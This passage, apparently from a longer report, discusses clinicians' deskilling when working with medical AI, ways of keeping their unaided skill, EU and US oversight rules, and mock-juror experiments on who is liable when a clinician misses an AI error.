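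Lost skill and lost confidence affect the accuracy formula differently. Clinicians who lose skill correct fewer of the AI's errors and may also override more of its right answers. Clinicians who lose only confidence override the AI less often, so they correct fewer errors but also override fewer right answers. Showing them how they perform without the AI might be enough to restore their confidence, but regaining lost skill takes practice.

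### Which skills can clinicians afford to lose?

Clinicians have given up many skills as better tools arrived, and few people expect them to keep practising everything a machine now does well. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter that shares its title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, with the study it discusses. An endoscopist with a reliable AI might spend less effort scanning every frame for polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They argue that this shift is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent or wrong.

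AI has been compared to calculators and autopilot. People could safely let their arithmetic skills lapse because calculators almost never make mistakes and a rough estimate will expose most typing errors. Autopilot is less reassuring. In a reply to letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

Endoscopists need different skills to catch different AI errors. To reject a false mark, they have to tell a polyp from normal lining, which they can practise whenever the AI marks something. To find a polyp the AI missed, they have to search the whole picture themselves, and this is the skill they are most likely to lose if they rely on the marks. They also need to handle the camera well, because the AI can't mark a polyp that never appears on the screen. According to Levartovsky and Kopylov, current systems don't warn endoscopists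 that they may have left part of the bowel unexamined.

A hospital could reasonably decide to let its endoscopists lose the skill of searching without AI if the AI were good enough. But it could then no longer count on them to catch what the AI misses, and it would need a plan for when the system is down.

### Ways to keep the skill

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills. The most obvious safeguard is regular work without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off.

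The colonoscopy studies indirectly test whether working without AI preserves skill. The Japanese endoscopists worked without AI in half of the rooms, and their unaided detection did not decline. But the Polish endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and their unaided detection fell. If AI caused that fall, frequent unaided work didn't prevent it. Unaided practice might preserve skill better if endoscopists also learned what they had missed.

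Patients may also get worse care when clinicians work without AI. Agarwal and colleagues raise this concern about reserving some X-rays for trainees to report unaided. A hospital could solve this by running the AI on each X-ray after the trainee has reported it. This is harder with colonoscopy, because if the AI finds a missed polyp on the recording afterwards, the patient could need a second procedure.

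Clinicians can practise in simulation without putting patients at risk. Bainbridge thought that even a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies. Agarwal and colleagues describe RadBytes, a program that uses a language model to give trainees feedback on their practice X-ray reports. It can't show trainees where the abnormality is on the image, and Agarwal and colleagues don't report whether it improves trainees' unaided reading.

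Clinicians could also record their own reading before they see the AI's. The experiments described earlier tested this only as a way to catch errors, and were too short to show whether it preserves skill over months or years. It seems likely to help because the clinician still does all the work, but that also means losing much of the time AI could save. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a version for trainees in which the software hides its output from anyone not yet qualified to report alone. Recording a reading first wouldn't suit colonoscopy, where the AI marks polyps while the endoscopist is looking for them.

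Finally, hospitals could assess how well clinicians perform without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Sánchez also proposes audits of unassisted competence, but acknowledges that the audits need testing. Agarwal and colleagues think it reasonable to keep AI out of the test that radiology trainees take before working on call.

A hospital would need a long time to detect a decline in one endoscopist's skill from routine records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 of that person's unaided colonoscopies from before the change and another 820 from after it. Most of the experienced Norwegian endoscopists did between 80 and 325 in each phase. A hospital could pool its endoscopists' results, but it would miss a serious decline in one of them.

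Testing clinicians on recordings or images with known answers would be much quicker, because the hospital could include as many difficult cases as it wanted. But if the Polish endoscopists had become less attentive without losing skill, they might have concentrated during such a test and passed it, yet still missed polyps the next time they worked without AI.

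## Who is responsible when a clinician misses an AI error?

An endocrinologist sees what looks like a benign cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags the nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) uses this case to show that the doctor takes a risk either way. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means justifying and documenting the decision not to do a biopsy, and reassuring the patient. If the AI was right, overriding it delays the patient's treatment, and the doctor may be liable.

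US medical boards hold the doctor responsible for missing an AI error. European law gives the AI's maker and the hospital duties of their own, but most of these don't apply yet. Too few patients have sued over medical AI to show how courts will divide the blame, so the best evidence comes from experiments with mock jurors.

### What European law asks of makers and hospitals

The AI Act's article on human oversight (the European Commission's *Article 14*) requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The maker must enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

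The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, suspend its use if normal use may be dangerous, report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

The endocrinologist would have the right to override the flag, and the hospital would have to provide the training and authority to do so. Neither article specifies who compensates the patient if the override is wrong.

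The duty on automation bias is also weak. In Qazi's trial, planted errors misled even the physicians trained in AI, so awareness of the problem doesn't solve it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts this duty on makers without properly addressing design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Society of Radiology wants research on mental load to establish how much oversight a person can manage.

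#### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties, giving hospitals and makers more time to prepare than they expected. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

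Most AI medical devices fall under the later date. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, which is true of the vast majority of AI devices, including diagnostic imaging software. The thyroid tool would almost certainly count as high-risk.

The duties won't apply to devices already on the market by August 2028 unless the maker significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore use an older thyroid tool for years without having to meet the duties in Article 26. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030, which may apply to many public hospitals.

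The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection. The Commission can limit the design duties in Article 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26. The Commission has separately proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, so the rules may change again before 2028.

*The EU AI Act* reports that only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU-commissioned survey felt ready for the Act, so the extra time may be useful.

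### What US regulators expect clinicians to check

In the United States, some software is exempt from regulation as a medical device partly because a clinician can check its advice. Congress created this exemption in 2016. To qualify, the software must let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

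FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. According to The National Law Review, the agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. This is sensible because a doctor with two minutes to decide can't check much.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the thyroid tool doesn't qualify for the exemption because it analyses medical images. A program that suggests a diagnosis from a written description and shows its reasons might qualify. The FDA would not then have assessed the program as a device, so patients would depend more on their doctor's review.

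The test concerns whether the software lets a clinician review its reasons, but a clinician who can review them may still accept a wrong answer. In Chanda's dermatology experiment, physicians could read the system's sources but often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, are less willing to divide the blame. In April 2024 their federation adopted a policy that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, points out that the same policy accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, though they still have to justify what they did with it.

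Ashoo, a physician, doubts that clinicians can always verify an AI's answer. They have to check that its sources exist and support its claims, that it has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first check is easy, but the last can take as much work as answering the question without AI. Ashoo also cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in a language model's medical information.

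### How mock jurors judge radiologists who disagreed with AI

Mock jurors are harsher on a radiologist who misses an abnormality if an AI found it. In an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists facing lawsuits for missing one. One case involved a brain bleed, and participants read versions with different information about the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed.

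| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (no AI in the case) | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Almost 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants sided with the radiologist almost 20 percentage points less often when an AI had been right than when there was no AI. When the AI had made the same mistake, they sided with the radiologist only slightly more often than with no AI, unless they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is always right, and says that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it makes mistakes.

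Hindsight probably adds to the effect. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors find it hard to excuse an expert for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out. Some hospitals store the AI's marks permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so the patient's lawyer may have a scan with the missed spot already marked.

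#### Reading the scan twice

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects the verdict. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Some were told that the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing it.

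Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75%) after a single reading and in 74 of 140 (53%) after two, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The rate after two readings is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, so an extra reading seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI. We can't tell whether participants valued the second look or that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's.

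A hospital might adopt double reading for this legal protection even if it doesn't help patients. In the experiments by Schlicker and Pesapane, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice were still easily misled when it was wrong. The extra reading also takes time that radiologists could spend on other patients.

#### Following AI on a cancer drug

Experiments on treatment decisions give a less worrying result for doctors who disagree with AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had followed or rejected an AI's treatment advice and harmed the patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants. The researchers also recruited physicians in Germany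 because courts there rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge.

In the case, a woman with ovarian cancer came to harm after her doctor chose either the standard chemotherapy dose or a nonstandard one. The AI had recommended one of the two. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
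| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Among US adults, the AI's agreement with the doctor raised the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who rejects an AI's unusual advice and gives standard care loses the first benefit but gains the second, and these roughly cancel out, while a doctor who rejects standard advice loses both.

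Every average was above 4, the middle of the scale, so on average participants found even the lowest-rated decision more reasonable than not. But jurors have to reach a verdict, so a small difference in average ratings could change some verdicts.

In all of these simplified experiments, participants judged a short written case online, without a trial or testimony from rival experts. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the US participants under rules set in advance, for example for failing attention checks. Their physicians all came from four academic hospitals and may know less about a given specialty than a court's expert would.

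None of the experiments matches the thyroid case. The chemotherapy results suggest that jurors would accept the doctor's decision to override the AI if standard practice is to leave such a cyst alone. But the brain-bleed results suggest they would be much less forgiving once they learned that the AI had correctly identified a cancer.

### Does the fear of lawsuits make clinicians follow AI?

The juror experiments give clinicians a reason to follow an AI when it flags a problem, but they don't show that clinicians do so. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, thinks radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI, because their disagreement "will be used against" them if they are wrong. The patient then faces anxiety and further tests.

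Suppose an AI flags 100 nodules that look benign to doctors, and five are cancer. If the doctors override every flag, five patients get a late diagnosis and may sue. If they accept every flag, 95 patients have a biopsy they didn't need, but few are likely to sue. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid lawsuits would order all 100 biopsies.

Doctors are under less pressure to agree with the AI when it finds nothing. A doctor who still suspects a problem can order a test with little legal risk, and in the brain-bleed experiment, agreeing with an AI that had missed the bleed gave only slight protection against liability. Liability may therefore push doctors to act whenever they suspect a problem or the AI flags one, as in the rule Mahdavi and colleagues considered for heart scans.

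Whether fear of lawsuits is bad for patients depends on how often the AI's flags are right. In the aortic stenosis study, cardiologists rejected correct flags in about one in six severe cases, and some fear of being sued might have helped those patients. If most of a tool's flags are false, the same fear would do more harm than good.

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for AI errors. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

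### An error that no doctor at the bedside could see

The thyroid case is relatively easy in one respect, because the endocrinologist can see the cyst and has a reason to doubt the AI. Doctors sometimes have no such reason. The Regulatory Review describes the legal scholar Nicholson Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease.

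Suppose another hospital buys this algorithm. One night, when no radiologist is on duty, it reports a patient's X-ray as clear. The emergency doctor sees nothing wrong on the X-ray either, the symptoms fit a mild infection, and the patient is sent home. Two days later the patient returns with severe pneumonia, and a radiologist finds a faint shadow on the first X-ray.

The doctor had only one film and a plausible answer, and could not tell that the algorithm had learned the wrong thing. The developer could have discovered this by testing the algorithm at other hospitals, as could this hospital by first running it on its own patients without using the results in their care. Proposals about responsibility should account for cases like this.

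#### Keeping clinicians accountable for treatment

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) presents Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman's argument that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions, however accurate AI becomes. They reason that AI may identify the disease, but the choice of treatment depends on which risks a particular patient should accept. Good doctors sometimes depart from the technically correct answer because a patient's goals or circumstances differ from those of the trial participants, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

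They also think that accountability improves decisions, because a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That is plausible, but the direct evidence is weak. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians that they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy. However, those physicians weren't treating real patients and had nothing to lose, so the experiment isn't a good test of the claim.

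In the pneumonia case, the emergency doctor should answer for the decision to send the patient home and for making sure the patient knew when to come back. Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. The doctor reasoned about the discharge but couldn't have reasoned about what the algorithm had learned. Parsons and Rodman's argument supports holding the doctor accountable for the discharge, but gives little reason to blame them for the algorithm's flaw.

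Their condition is harder to meet when clinicians are on the loop, an arrangement Rodman has also recommended. If an AI renews a prescription and no physician looks at it, as Utah plans to eventually allow for most renewals, no clinician has reasoned about that patient. Someone else would have to answer for the renewal, perhaps whoever decided that the system could act alone.

#### Moving responsibility to developers and hospitals

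Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that having a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who become the final guarantors of a product they didn't build. Regulators expect clinicians, who already have little time or attention to spare, to look after patients and also detect errors in systems whose inner workings they can't see.

The pneumonia case strongly supports this objection, because the developer has less reason to test the algorithm at other hospitals if the emergency doctor takes all the blame. But many tools have no outside developer to hold responsible. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often build the risk scores used in their own emergency departments, and that nobody regulates these scores. The objection also doesn't mean clinicians should stop reviewing AI outputs, because the endocrinologist in their own example has noticed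 something the AI may have got wrong.

Abulibdeh and colleagues go further, arguing that liability should move from clinicians to the organisations that design and use AI. They consider clinicians' review largely symbolic because time pressure and automation bias often reduce it to quick approval. They also propose that communities should have the power to suspend harmful systems, and that clinicians should treat AI output as one input among several when they discuss a case.

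Treating AI as one voice among several wouldn't have helped the patient with pneumonia, because nobody in the room knew the algorithm was unreliable. A community board could have suspended the algorithm, but only after somebody noticed a pattern of missed cases. Holding the hospital and the developer liable would give both a financial reason to test the algorithm before anyone relied on it.

Making hospitals pay for every AI error would also have drawbacks. A hospital might order its doctors never to contradict the software, or give up a tool that does more good than harm. It may also be unable to check what the developer doesn't disclose. Price notes that fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data, so hospitals often couldn't tell whether a system suited their patients.

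#### Giving clinicians less to check

Price would ask less of clinicians. Where they stay in the loop, regulators and hospitals should give them clear, limited tasks and training, and continue to monitor the AI. For the thyroid tool, a limited task might be to confirm that the AI has marked a real nodule and to add any information about the patient that the AI lacks. The endocrinologist would then be responsible for doing that properly, and the hospital and the maker would be responsible for the tool's general accuracy.

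In the longer term, Price wants regulators to test some systems with minimal help from clinicians and approve them to work that way, with experts checking random samples afterwards. Such systems could be useful in places with few specialists. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that where clinicians have very many patients, relying on a human who is always available is unrealistic and may add to the risk.

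Price's proposal deals with the pneumonia case better than the others do, provided that the tests use films from several hospitals. If the algorithm was right on 95% of films where it was developed and 80% elsewhere, a test on 300 films from a new hospital would produce about 60 errors instead of the expected 15, a difference no emergency doctor could notice from one night's patients.

But tests can't cover every hospital, and equipment and patients change after approval. If a system works without clinicians, nobody is there to notice an error that a clinician could have seen, such as the flag on the cyst. And when an approved system harms someone, the patient still needs a person or organisation to hold responsible. Price's proposal would make such cases rarer, but courts or legislators would still have to decide who pays.

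### Proving what went wrong

Courts could assign responsibility according to what each party could have known. The emergency doctor would be responsible for the examination and the discharge, the hospital for not testing the AI locally, and the developer for testing it at only one hospital. A court would need to know what the AI displayed, which version was running, and what the hospital and the developer had already learned about its errors.

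Responsibility for a missed AI error may be difficult to establish. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that when nobody can explain how a system reached its output, it is hard to show what caused an error. The patient may also learn of the error only after the hospital has deleted the system's logs. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep these logs for at least six months, but a missed cancer can take longer than that to discover, and malpractice cases that reach court take years. Once the logs are deleted, the clinician's signature on the report may be the only evidence left of who decided what.
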